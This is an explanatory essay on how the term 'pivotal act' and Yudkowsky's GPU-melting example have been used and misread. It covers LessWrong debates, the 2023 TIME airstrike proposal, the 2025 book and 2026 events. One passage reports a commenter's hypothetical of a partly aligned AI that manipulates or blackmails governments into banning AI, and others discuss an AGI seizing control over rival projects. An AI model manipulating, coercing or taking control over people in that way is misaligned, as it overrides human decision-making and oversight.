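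But he asked more than this of Critch. He said that nobody can evaluate whether a proposal is less scary while it is vague, yet he doesn't name the act he prefers. Readers can't tell whether it would hurt fewer people than melting the GPUs, who would run it, or what would happen to countries that resisted. He could fairly reply that he only claimed it was easier to align, not less scary, but readers can't check that claim either.

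Bensinger's standard is even harder to reconcile with silence, because he wanted people to blurt out their actual views and accept the consequences. Someone who follows this advice can't withhold the central part of their view just because it would sound bad, though they could still withhold it for another reason, such as fear that publication would ruin the plan.

Yudkowsky's two explanations of the example are also in some tension. He had told Ngo that it let him avoid the political problem with a truthful denial, and he told Critch that it was frank. Both can be true, since the example is frank about how drastic an act must be and evasive about which act he wants. But the frankness works only if people stay worried after hearing the example, and he offered the denial so that they would stop worrying.

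## How one example came to stand for the whole idea

In November 2023, Johannes C. Mayer posted *Pivotal Acts might Not be What You Think they are* on LessWrong, as a short guide for people who hadn't read the Arbital page. A confused commenter asked why he had left out "the canonical example" of melting all the GPUs in the world and then shutting down.

Another reader replied that this wouldn't count as a pivotal act unless the system kept melting new GPUs and withstood the opposition, and was told, "Yeah, good point."

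The first commenter had sensible reasons for liking the example. It needs only an AI with a limited task, which should be easier to build than one with open-ended goals, and it makes clear how the world would change. But the version the commenter remembered doesn't meet the definition, because it includes the melting without the enforcement.

The undated FAQ entry *What are "pivotal acts"?* describes a similar change in how people generally use the term, then mentions Yudkowsky's narrower meaning.

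| | Arbital | Typical use, according to the FAQ |
|---|---|---|
| Does the act need a powerful AI? | No | Yes |
| Does somebody act unilaterally? | Not necessarily | Yes |
| What does it achieve? | A large positive difference a billion years later | Much less risk from AI, usually through delay or limits on who can build it |
| Example | Uploading researchers | Destroying important computing hardware |

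In every row, typical use is closer to the GPU example than Arbital's definition is. A personal wiki's page on pivotal acts also lists melting all GPUs first, then making progress on alignment faster than humans can. Both examples come from Yudkowsky's conversation with Ngo, and neither is on Arbital's list. This fits Raymond Arnold's impression that most people picked up the term from context.

### Delays without a second step

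Arnold had complained about a different misuse of the term 17 months before Mayer. In *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, published in June 2022, he wrote that people were stretching the term to cover anything that delays AGI for a few years or decades. He told readers to read Arbital's existing definition and warned that they might otherwise have a confusing time arguing with people close to MIRI.

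A commenter pointed out that a delay can still be part of a pivotal act if someone has a way to use the time. For example, a six-year delay is enough if a second plan is sure to succeed once humanity has survived for six years after AGI arrives. The pivotal acts this commenter had seen from Yudkowsky delay AGI for as long as necessary, which avoids betting that people will finish something very new by a deadline. Another commenter's usual example was to delay AGI by ten years and solve alignment in that time. They thought alignment would be much easier once people knew what AGI looked like, but not easy enough to solve in the roughly six-month lead they believed OpenAI then had.

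The people Arnold had in mind were apparently not thinking about a second step. When one participant raised it with some of them in person, the response was "oh....", as if they hadn't known about the requirement. This is a small piece of evidence that the strict definition is useful for catching a mistake people actually make.

Arnold's post doesn't link this mistake to the GPU example, but the example could easily encourage it. Melting every GPU once would delay AI development, but the example includes no step after that. Someone who learned the term from it could reasonably conclude that a big enough delay makes an act pivotal.

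### Does the term favour heroic acts?

Another commenter under Arnold's post thought dropping the term would help more than using it correctly. They argued that it artificially divides the range of possible actions and steers people towards heroic ones, although people mostly make complex systems safer in other ways.

The critic called this a "wrong-way reduction", the writer David Chapman's phrase for replacing a messy problem with a tidy one that is harder. Inventing stories about nanobots that destroy GPUs is tidier and easier than reducing the danger from AI, but finding a story that would work may be harder. The critic also challenged readers to name any pivotal acts from the past three billion years.

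They used a nuclear power plant as an example. Most of a plant's safety comes from engineers intervening at many points and adding layers of defence, so that one failure doesn't lead to the next. A heroic act can occasionally prevent a disaster. Firefighters might supply emergency cooling, and a SWAT team would have prevented the Chernobyl disaster if it had stormed the control room and shut the reactor down safely.

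For AI, the critic suggested looking for forces that push in a good direction, such as profit, culture or the usefulness of a technique, and then for whoever or whatever can exert them. The critic expected developers to want parts of alignment anyway, because aligned systems may perform better, but didn't claim that this incentive would be enough.

A defender of the term replied that these objections are too general. If AGI destroys the world by default, and no smooth process leads from 2022 to a good future without major deliberate actions, then someone relying on a rule of thumb about complex systems would not notice that this case is an exception. The defender added that the lack of earlier pivotal acts proves little, since AGI is new, and thought people had more often made the opposite mistake of staying vague, which lets them avoid planning and facing unpleasant trade-offs.

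The critic objected that "mostly" had disappeared from their claim. They supported somebody trying to find a pivotal act, though they expected the attempt to fail, and wanted many other people to try something else.

The two sides disagree mainly about whether small improvements reach everyone who could cause a catastrophe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 projects each independently have a 10% chance of causing one. The world then has about a 12% chance of surviving all 20. If many small improvements cut each project's risk to 1%, the chance of survival rises to about 82%. But if one of the 20 ignores the improvements and has a 90% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of survival falls to about 8%.

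The best reason to doubt the analogy is that the operator of a power plant can install every layer of defence, but no one operates all the AI projects in the world. The critic could answer that profit also influences careless projects, so perhaps none would ignore the improvements completely.

Arnold took a position between the two. He didn't necessarily disagree with the critic, and he thought it plausible that people don't need the term's all-or-nothing implication. But he wrote that anyone who dislikes the term should stop using it rather than water it down. He argued that humanity still has to get out of what he called the acute risk period, when somebody could build an AGI that kills everyone, and that many vague plans sound helpful but wouldn't accomplish this even if people carried out all of them.

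The critic agreed that it is useful to ask what safe end a plan implies, but still rejected the assumption that small changes generally don't add up. Arnold's reply justifies asking whether a set of plans would end the danger, but not whether each plan would do so alone. The term "pivotal act" makes the second question tempting, but a plan can fail that test and still be useful, just as a cooling pump helps keep a power plant safe but can't do so by itself.

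### Mayer's act without a central controller

Mayer complained that many readers think a pivotal act means deploying an AGI to take over the world in some dystopian way. They tell him that letting a powerful AI loose is dangerous, as if that were the defining feature of a pivotal act. He answered that an act only has to end the danger from misaligned AGI and leave humanity able to flourish. A global institution that regulates AI effectively would qualify, and so would eating ten bananas in 60 seconds, if that somehow stopped anyone from ever deploying a misaligned AGI.

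He then conceded a good deal to the people he was correcting. Preventing every misaligned AGI takes a lot of control over the world, he wrote, so in that sense somebody does have to take it over to some extent. He thought supporters of regulation overlook that effective regulation also gives some institution a great deal of control.

His alternative was a hypothetical article that would spread widely and explain alignment so clearly that nobody who read it could build a misaligned AGI by accident. The author would need only an internet connection, and control would afterwards be spread across the readers' brains, with no central body in charge.

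When a commenter asked about people who might destroy the world deliberately, Mayer said he was assuming that nobody wanted to. Without that assumption, he thought the article might still build enough support for effective regulation. Nobody knows how to write such an article, so it is hardly a practical plan, but it works as a counterexample because it fits the definition without weapons, an AGI or a ruling group.

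Another commenter disliked the term "pivotal act" because it implies that one action has to remove the risk. They expected that if AI takes months or longer to become overwhelmingly powerful, people and AIs will lower the risk through many actions. They also thought that picturing a single act makes the idea seem authoritarian and fantastical to anyone involved in real politics, and they preferred the term "positively transformative AI".

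Mayer replied that any sequence of actions can have a single name. If X, Y and Z are actions, one can define

ω = [X, Y, Z]

and call ω the act. Uploading a human already works like this, since the phrase stands for a great many steps over a long time. This is logically correct, and it means that Critch's alternative, in which several institutions each do part of the work, would also be a pivotal act if it succeeded. But the commenter was worried about what politicians hear in the word "act", and they won't hear ω.

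Mayer later wrote that the post had mostly helped clear up his own confusion. Before writing it, he had implicitly assumed that every pivotal act must directly give some entity enough power to save the world. Now he thought he might come up with acts he couldn't have thought of before. This is the most direct evidence that the usual picture narrows people's thinking, because it comes from someone who had read the definition, often used the term and recommended the Arbital page to others.

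The discussion under his post moved away from hardware. One commenter argued that durably changing many people's minds would be enough, and described two ways it could happen. In the first, a misaligned AI narrowly fails to take over, kills tens of thousands to millions of people, and frightens governments into banning AI development. The commenter called this an incredibly dumb idea and stressed that they weren't advocating it. In the second, a partly aligned AI manipulates or blackmails the major governments into a ban and then switches itself off. Mayer gave the first probably less than a 10% chance of working, because governments might respond by building their own AGI. Both suggestions were spectacular, as the critic of heroic acts would have predicted, even though the thread was meant to correct the dystopian picture.

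### Where the confusion came from

A commenter under Mayer's post called the GPU example canonical, probably more because Yudkowsky repeated it than because it is vivid. He used it in his conversation with Ngo and again in *AGI Ruin*, both of which many more people probably read than the Arbital page. Vividness probably helped, but uploading is vivid too. Arbital describes uploading in far more detail than anything to do with destroying hardware, and the FAQ still used the hardware example.

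The Arbital page itself was part of the problem. One reader opened it on Arnold's advice and soon gave up. They objected that it calls stretching the term discourteous, although hardly anyone had heard of "guarded terms", and that it introduces several synonyms, related terms and deprecated terms almost at once. They suspected that the "AI alignment researchers" whose usage it reports were about half a dozen people talking in MIRI's office. The reader saw the page as an attempt to control how they thought about the subject, and decided to keep using "pivotal act" the way other people do.

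Someone replied that this reaction was oversensitive, and that Yudkowsky had been drafting background reading on an unfinished website, not writing for LessWrong. That is a fair excuse for the page, but the reader still left without learning the definition.

Some commenters blamed the name. One said "pivotal act" sounds like something a journalist might make up, and proposed "gigayear benefit", a term ugly enough that few people would borrow it. Another thought jargon would change whatever words were chosen, and that writers should explain which meaning they intend.

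People who know the definition well can also get it wrong. In the discussion of a 2024 post about an AI that shuts down all competing projects, someone cited the guarded definition to argue that an act must buy ample time to be pivotal. Another participant quoted Arbital's uploading example, which counts as pivotal even though the researchers might fail, and the first person agreed. The post's writer then went through the comments on Critch's April 2022 post and found several people, apparently including Yudkowsky, using "pivotal act" to mean more or less the same thing as shutting down every rival project.

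This makes the readers Mayer complained about look less careless. They had inferred from the advocates' examples that a pivotal act means one group gaining control over everyone else's AI projects. That definition is wrong, since human enhancement and Mayer's article would both count as pivotal acts, but it is a fairly accurate description of what advocates usually discussed. Mayer himself said that every pivotal act he knew of would eventually have to produce some powerful controlling structure. An outsider who worries about that structure has understood the proposal, and a better definition wouldn't remove the worry.

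### The example and the definition since 2024

Both the hardware example and the definition are still in use. *Pivotal Acts*, LessWrong's index of posts on the subject, includes a September 2024 question about whether bacteria that decompose metal would be a pivotal weak act, which sounds like the GPU example with microbes in place of machines. In an August 2025 post also listed there, Otto Barten offers "a better version" of what his title calls "the pivotal act". The singular fits a term that many people associate with one scheme, although it can also just mean the concept.

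*BCI Cognition Enhancement Can Reduce X-Risk*, a post from May 2026, links to Arnold's defence of the definition. BCI stands for brain-computer interface. Human enhancement is also one of Arbital's examples.

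## How outsiders read the examples and later proposals of force

In 2022, a reader of *AGI Ruin* on the Effective Altruism Forum worried that a team might act on Yudkowsky's example after reading repeatedly that the first group with an AGI should "(metaphorically) burn all GPUs", even if the team's AGI was unaligned or too weak to do so without catastrophic damage. The reader also thought the suggestion encouraged racing, one of the harms Critch had described that spring, and made the AI safety community "seem thoroughly supervillain-y".

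The word "metaphorically" suggests that this reader knew Yudkowsky was not announcing a plan. Yudkowsky's denial may reassure people who think he wants to melt the chips himself, but it can't reassure someone who worries about what others will do with the idea.

To imitate the example, a team would have to remember the act but forget that Yudkowsky rejects it because he thinks aligning an AGI to do it would be too hard. People do forget parts of the example, as did the commenter who called it canonical in 2023. No team has had an AGI that could attempt the act, so nobody knows how likely imitation is.

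Another reader thought that taking over the world seemed to be "a core part of the plan for Yudkowsky and others", and feared a totalitarian regime that nobody could ever remove. Someone replied that an AGI wouldn't need prisons or executions to enforce a ban, because anyone who tried to build a rival would fail, as if they were fighting gravity. That might be kinder than a police state, but it doesn't address the reader's fear that the regime would be permanent.

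These readers already followed AI safety, so "supervillain-y" was a guess about how the example would look to outsiders. Nine months later, Yudkowsky addressed outsiders directly with a different proposal.

### A policy he did mean

In March 2023, an open letter called on AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Yudkowsky didn't sign it because he thought it asked for too little. On 29 March he responded in TIME with *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, where he called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large new training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries.

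Under his proposal, states would shut down the large GPU clusters, track every GPU sold, and limit the computing power anyone could use to train an AI. They would lower the limit as algorithms became more efficient. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, the members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even at some risk of a nuclear exchange.

This proposal and the GPU example can both end in the destruction of AI chips, so it is easy to confuse them.

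| | GPU example | TIME proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Why did he describe it? | To show how drastic a pivotal act would have to be | To tell governments what to do |
| Did he want anyone to do it? | No | Yes |
| Who would act? | One group | An alliance of states |
| What AI would they need? | One that can direct tiny machines all over the Earth | None |
| Which chips would they destroy? | All GPUs | Those in a data centre that defies the ban |
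| How could an owner avoid it? | No way | By not building the cluster |

Owners of existing clusters would still lose the use of them, but through law.

The TIME article reads more like what Yudkowsky recommended after he had lost hope in everything else, though a critic might take it as proof that he had meant something like this all along. In 2021 he was describing a job for an AGI, and in 2022 he scorned the idea that human institutions could deal with dangerous AGI projects. He was no more hopeful about those institutions by 2023. He wrote that he did not expect anyone to adopt the policy, and that he had spent twenty years trying to find options that were "Not This".

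It does confirm a narrower suspicion that a reader might have had in 2022, that he would accept destroying other people's chips by force, at least when an alliance of states does it to enforce a ban.

### Lawful force and countries that never signed

Yudkowsky added two clarifications within two days. On 30 March he defended his frankness much as he had to Critch, again citing Orwell. He wrote that laws and treaties ultimately rest on force, and that he had openly stated what his proposal would require so that people could argue it was too much. He thought it dishonest to call his proposal "violence", because ordinary people rightly distinguish lawful force from unlawful force.

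The next day he denied that he had suggested nuclear strikes. He wanted the alliance to use conventional weapons, even against a country that had nuclear weapons and threatened to retaliate. He also wanted the alliance to announce this clearly in advance, because if Russia, for example, believed that the allies would back down, it might build a GPU farm that they were determined to destroy, and both sides would stumble into a war.

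He conceded that most treaties bind only the countries that sign them, so an alliance that threatened a non-signatory would be doing something extraordinary. As a precedent he offered Israel's 1981 air raid on Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor. One reader of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that the raid was illegal under international law and that no treaty had authorised it, but thought Israel had made the right decision. In another exchange about the article, a participant objected to a summary of the plan as treaties "with teeth", saying that Yudkowsky wanted to attack countries whether or not they had signed.

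These are good objections, because he defended the airstrike as lawful force, and a group of states cannot make it lawful to bomb a country merely by agreeing among themselves. The country would know the rule beforehand and could avoid the strike by not building the data centre, but that would make the strike predictable rather than lawful.

Someone on LessWrong asked whether supporters of the ban would want China and Russia to bomb an American data centre if those two countries accepted the ban and the United States refused. At least two people said yes, one of them an American who considered American AI researchers a bigger threat than Russia. Their answers were consistent with the principle, and they also show how hard it would be to persuade the American public to accept that principle.

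### Headlines and laughter

Press coverage varied a good deal. Business Insider opened with the call to "shut it all down". Futurism quoted the sentence about airstrikes in full, although its story's web address reduced this to "bomb datacenters". Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* was the most hostile of the three and said that Yudkowsky wanted to threaten to "nuke countries that won’t stop researching the new technology".

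Yudkowsky had not written what the Vice sentence about nuking countries attributed to him. The headline is closer to his text, because he did write that diplomats should rank preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange. That ranking follows easily for someone who expects AI to kill every person on Earth. The Vice writer didn't expect this, because he thought current systems had little or no mind. Nuclear weapons already exist, so he saw Yudkowsky as accepting a real danger to avoid an imaginary one.

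Vice also argued that China and the United States would each treat an airstrike on their territory as the start of a war. Yudkowsky's plan depends on both countries joining the alliance, so Vice was describing a situation in which the plan had already failed. But Yudkowsky said little about how to bring them in, except that China would have to see that the United States was not seeking an advantage.

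The article came up at a White House press briefing the day after publication. Peter Doocy, a Fox News correspondent, told the press secretary that an expert from MIRI had warned that without an indefinite pause "literally everyone on Earth will die", and asked whether she agreed that this did not sound good. People laughed, according to the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023). Doocy said, "It sounds crazy. But is it?" Jean-Pierre answered that the administration had a comprehensive process in place. In Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development*, she ends the exchange by thanking Doocy "for the drama". She referred Fox News to the National Security Council, which had not commented more than 24 hours later.

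Neither Doocy nor Jean-Pierre mentioned airstrikes, so the laughter is not evidence that talk of force had damaged anyone's reputation. It suggests that the prediction of extinction sounded absurd in that room, or that Doocy delivered it well. The article had still brought the subject into a White House briefing within a day.

One blogger who largely shared Yudkowsky's fears wrote that he would have made the same core demand but left out the two sentences everybody was quoting. He also granted that the article may have found its audience because it was bold. Only one version was published, so nobody can tell whether it would have reached the briefing room without those sentences.

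### Critics who didn't mention the GPU example

Vice's writer searched Yudkowsky's past for something discreditable and found Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment about a future AI that tortures people who did not help to create it. Yudkowsky had banned discussion of it on his forum. The writer didn't mention the example of an AI that melts every GPU on Earth, although it would have suited the article better.

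Haldar's *AI doomers will doom us*, another hostile critique, attacked the airstrikes and discussed policing GPUs at length, but it didn't mention the GPU example either. Two critics are too few to show how often outsiders cite it. But the people who objected to the example, including Critch, aogara and the reader who wrote "supervillain-y", were all taking part in discussions among people concerned with AI safety. The outsiders were reacting to the airstrikes, so their alarm is poor evidence of the GPU example's effect.

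Haldar blamed the proposal on longtermism, the view that the interests of people in the far future should weigh heavily in today's decisions. He suggested that Yudkowsky could accept enormous suffering now because he weighed it against 10^58 possible future minds. This explanation fits the TIME article poorly, because Yudkowsky wrote there about the deaths of people alive now and about one child who had just lost a tooth.

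Haldar's better argument was about enforcement. Inspectors would have to look inside every data centre. Since people can also train AI on ordinary processors, the inspectors would have to watch those too, and encryption would make that harder. To catch secret chip factories, they would have to monitor industry and heavy electricity use. Haldar expected an agency with these powers to declare other technologies dangerous next. As an alternative, he pointed to the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on limits for their own work with recombinant DNA.

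Yudkowsky answered objections of this kind in a 2026 essay, *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. He wrote that countries had slowed the spread of nuclear weapons without an international agency giving everyone daily orders. Most people would hardly notice a rule against spending billions of dollars on smuggled chips and an illegal data centre. This argument is persuasive as long as dangerous training runs cost billions. But he expects algorithms to improve, so he wanted the limit to fall over time. As it fell, inspectors would have to watch more and more people.

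### What the 2025 book asked for

Yudkowsky and Soares proposed a very low limit on unmonitored computing power in their September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to a hostile review, they wanted to make it illegal to own more than eight of the best GPUs of 2024 without monitoring by an international body. Eight such chips fit in one server, which costs far less than a billion dollars. The reviewer added that states would have to be ready to bomb unregistered data centres even at the risk of nuclear war, "because datacenters can kill more people than nuclear weapons".

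The reviewer called the policies "basically nonsense" and compared the reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which a large enough stake outweighs everything else, however unlikely it is. The comparison doesn't fit two people who think extinction is the likely result of building superintelligence very well. It is a better criticism of readers who would support the same measures at a risk of 1%.

Readers who were worried about AI often judged the book's warning separately from its policy demands. One AI safety researcher praised the first two parts as the best introduction to the danger for a general audience, but would tell people to skip the third, which contains the demands. The forecaster Peter Wildeford thought the central claims were overconfident and warned about the downsides of a shutdown, but called the book "a much-needed missing piece". Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry,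 rejected the claim that everyone would die but agreed that governments should be more concerned.

A reviewer writing as Nomads Vagabonds accepted most of the warning but argued that the authors should have asked for less. In the reviewer's view, people who believe the apocalypse is coming should propose only what is politically acceptable, because even a 1% reduction in the risk is worth having. A defender of the book replied that this depends on whether the acceptable measures would work, since people who expect a catastrophe have no reason to recommend measures that won't stop it.

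A little arithmetic shows what they disagreed about. If a measure has a chance p of adoption and would lower the chance of extinction by r percentage points, asking for it is worth roughly

p × r

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a ban has a 2% chance of adoption and would lower the risk by 60 percentage points. Asking for it lowers the expected risk by 1.2 points. Asking for a modest measure with a 50% chance of adoption lowers the expected risk by 0.5 points if the measure would cut the risk by one point, and by 5 points if it would cut the risk by ten. Yudkowsky and Soares think modest measures do almost nothing, so for them the ban is the better request even though it is unlikely to be adopted. Someone who expects much more from modest measures would have reason to ask for those instead.

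The calculation leaves out how one request might affect the other. Another reviewer complained that the extreme demand "distracts" from better ones, and the philosopher William MacAskill used the same word. If talk of a ban lowers the modest measure's chances from 50% to 40%, the loss is a tenth of a point when modest measures are nearly useless and a full point when they are good. Arnold, who had defended the strict definition of a pivotal act, thought it reasonable for some people to make big demands while others made small ones. He may be right, since abolitionists also began with a demand that most people found unthinkable. But extreme demands that succeeded are better remembered than those that made their movements fail.

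One writer's reputation can also affect how outsiders see other safety researchers. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* to answer people who had told them their work would destroy the world. They found no single text that united the AI safety community, so they focused on Yudkowsky, whom they called its "central figure", and his new book. A researcher who wants only stricter testing may therefore have to defend the eight-GPU limit.

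### The attacks on Sam Altman's home

In April 2026, two violent incidents in one weekend led to a more serious accusation. On Friday, a 20-year-old man allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. On Sunday, police detained two other people after reports of a shot fired from a car outside the home. Broadband Breakfast's *Opposition Toward OpenAI Brings Two Violent Attacks on CEO’s Home* (2026) reported that nobody was hurt.

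People quickly blamed other people's writing for the violence. Altman hinted that a critical magazine investigation of him was to blame, which Mother Jones' *After the attack on Sam Altman's home* (2026) called unsubstantiated. The Dossier's *AI Doomers Built a Radical Ideology. Now Their Followers Are Acting On It* blamed people who warn of extinction, citing Yudkowsky's TIME article and book among its examples. The suspect in the first attack had belonged to a public chat server run by PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development. His membership doesn't show that he had read the article or the book, or that either moved him to violence, and PauseAI condemned the attack.

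The Dossier also made a philosophical argument that doesn't depend on what the suspect had read. It asked why people who believe AI threatens everyone's life should stop at opinion pieces and conference speeches. It accepted that the movement's leaders sincerely opposed violence but said they had never explained why their own reasoning didn't lead to it.

Yudkowsky answered in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* that violence would not work. If Demis Hassabis himself tried to shut down Google DeepMind, Google would replace him. If one company collapsed, others would buy the chips it would have bought. Shutting down 5% of AI research would not save 5% of humanity, because everyone would still die, just slightly later. He argued that only a ban that applies everywhere can help, and that attacks make a ban less likely because they reduce public sympathy for the movement.

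He based this argument on results because he thought some people would not believe an appeal to his side's morals. That makes it useful for dissuading someone tempted by violence, but it also depends on the facts, as does his engineering reason for rejecting the GPU scheme. Elsewhere in the essay he gave a reason that depends less on the facts, which is that people need to know who may use force against them and how to avoid it, and they can't know this if anyone with a grievance may attack. He wrote that Altman should have to fear only the law, not "fire in the night".

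One commenter accepted the value of predictable force but denied that states always supply it. Some governments punish people arbitrarily, and in the English Civil War Parliament defended the established rules against the king. This is a fair point about bad governments, but it does little to justify throwing a firebomb at a house.

Yudkowsky concluded in his 2026 essay that any force without "the shape of law" would fail to solve the problem. Taken literally, that also rules out a lone group melting the world's GPUs. He was writing about what people can do today, without an aligned AGI, so he may not have meant to withdraw what he told Ngo in 2021. But someone who read only the essay would think he opposed unilateral force on principle, an impression the 2021 conversation doesn't give.

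He also complained in the essay that opponents misquote him as calling for "bombing datacenters". They are wrong to put the phrase in quotation marks, and it omits that states would carry out the strike in response to a broken ban. But it accurately describes the last step in his plan, which is an airstrike on a data centre.

### Did pivotal acts stay outside the Overton window?

In 2022, Yudkowsky wrote that all known pivotal acts were outside the Overton window and would probably stay there. Since then, people with far more political standing than him have publicly discussed slowing AI down, and even attacking data centres.

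Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025 with former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then CEO of Scale AI. They argued that if one state makes an aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI, its rivals can sabotage the project, starting with covert cyberattacks and going as far as missile strikes on data centres. They expected the threat to deter such bids, much as nuclear arsenals deter nuclear attacks, and called the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

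Similar ideas had already come up in the forums. In 2022, a defender of pivotal acts pointed out that nuclear deterrence had also been an extreme and novel strategy in its day. In the 2023 discussion of the TIME article, one participant hoped that countries would sabotage one another's AI projects, so that the Earth might "uncoordinate" its way out of building AGI if it could not coordinate. By 2025, a former head of Google had publicly backed a related idea.

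But mutual sabotage is only partly like a pivotal act. States can do it with the hackers and missiles they already have, and each attack delays only one project, so they have to keep watching and threatening one another for as long as anyone can build a dangerous AI. In Arbital's card game, this would slow the dealing without changing the deck. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also wanted the United States to keep competing in AI, which a group that had melted every GPU would not allow.

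The 2026 calls to pace AI development are milder still. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published that September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the speed of progress across the industry, and seeking cooperation between countries. Altman publicly agreed that the industry needed to pace itself. Four years earlier, it would have been remarkable for the heads of two competing laboratories to say this. But Amodei's plan would not force a careless company to stop, as a pivotal act would. Pacing could contribute to what Critch calls a pivotal process if companies and governments used the extra time well.

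People may also talk more about destroying data centres for reasons unrelated to AI safety. In March 2026, Iran's Revolutionary Guard threatened the "complete and utter annihilation" of an OpenAI data centre in Abu Dhabi, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Will Be Met With Violence*. A military threat against an American company's property is not evidence of whether people would accept an airstrike to prevent extinction.

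Yudkowsky's expectation has held up reasonably well for the kind of act he usually discussed, in which one group uses an AGI to stop everyone else without asking them. Amodei, Hendrycks and the others did not propose that. Government action, however, has become easier to propose. Yudkowsky says that some politicians planning a national ban on new data centres asked for his opinion, and that they added limits on GPU exports after he told them an AI in another country could kill people just as easily.

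He also overstated the claim by writing "all". Many people find human intelligence enhancement, one of Arbital's potential pivotal acts, strange or objectionable, but it is much easier to defend in public than melting the world's GPUs.
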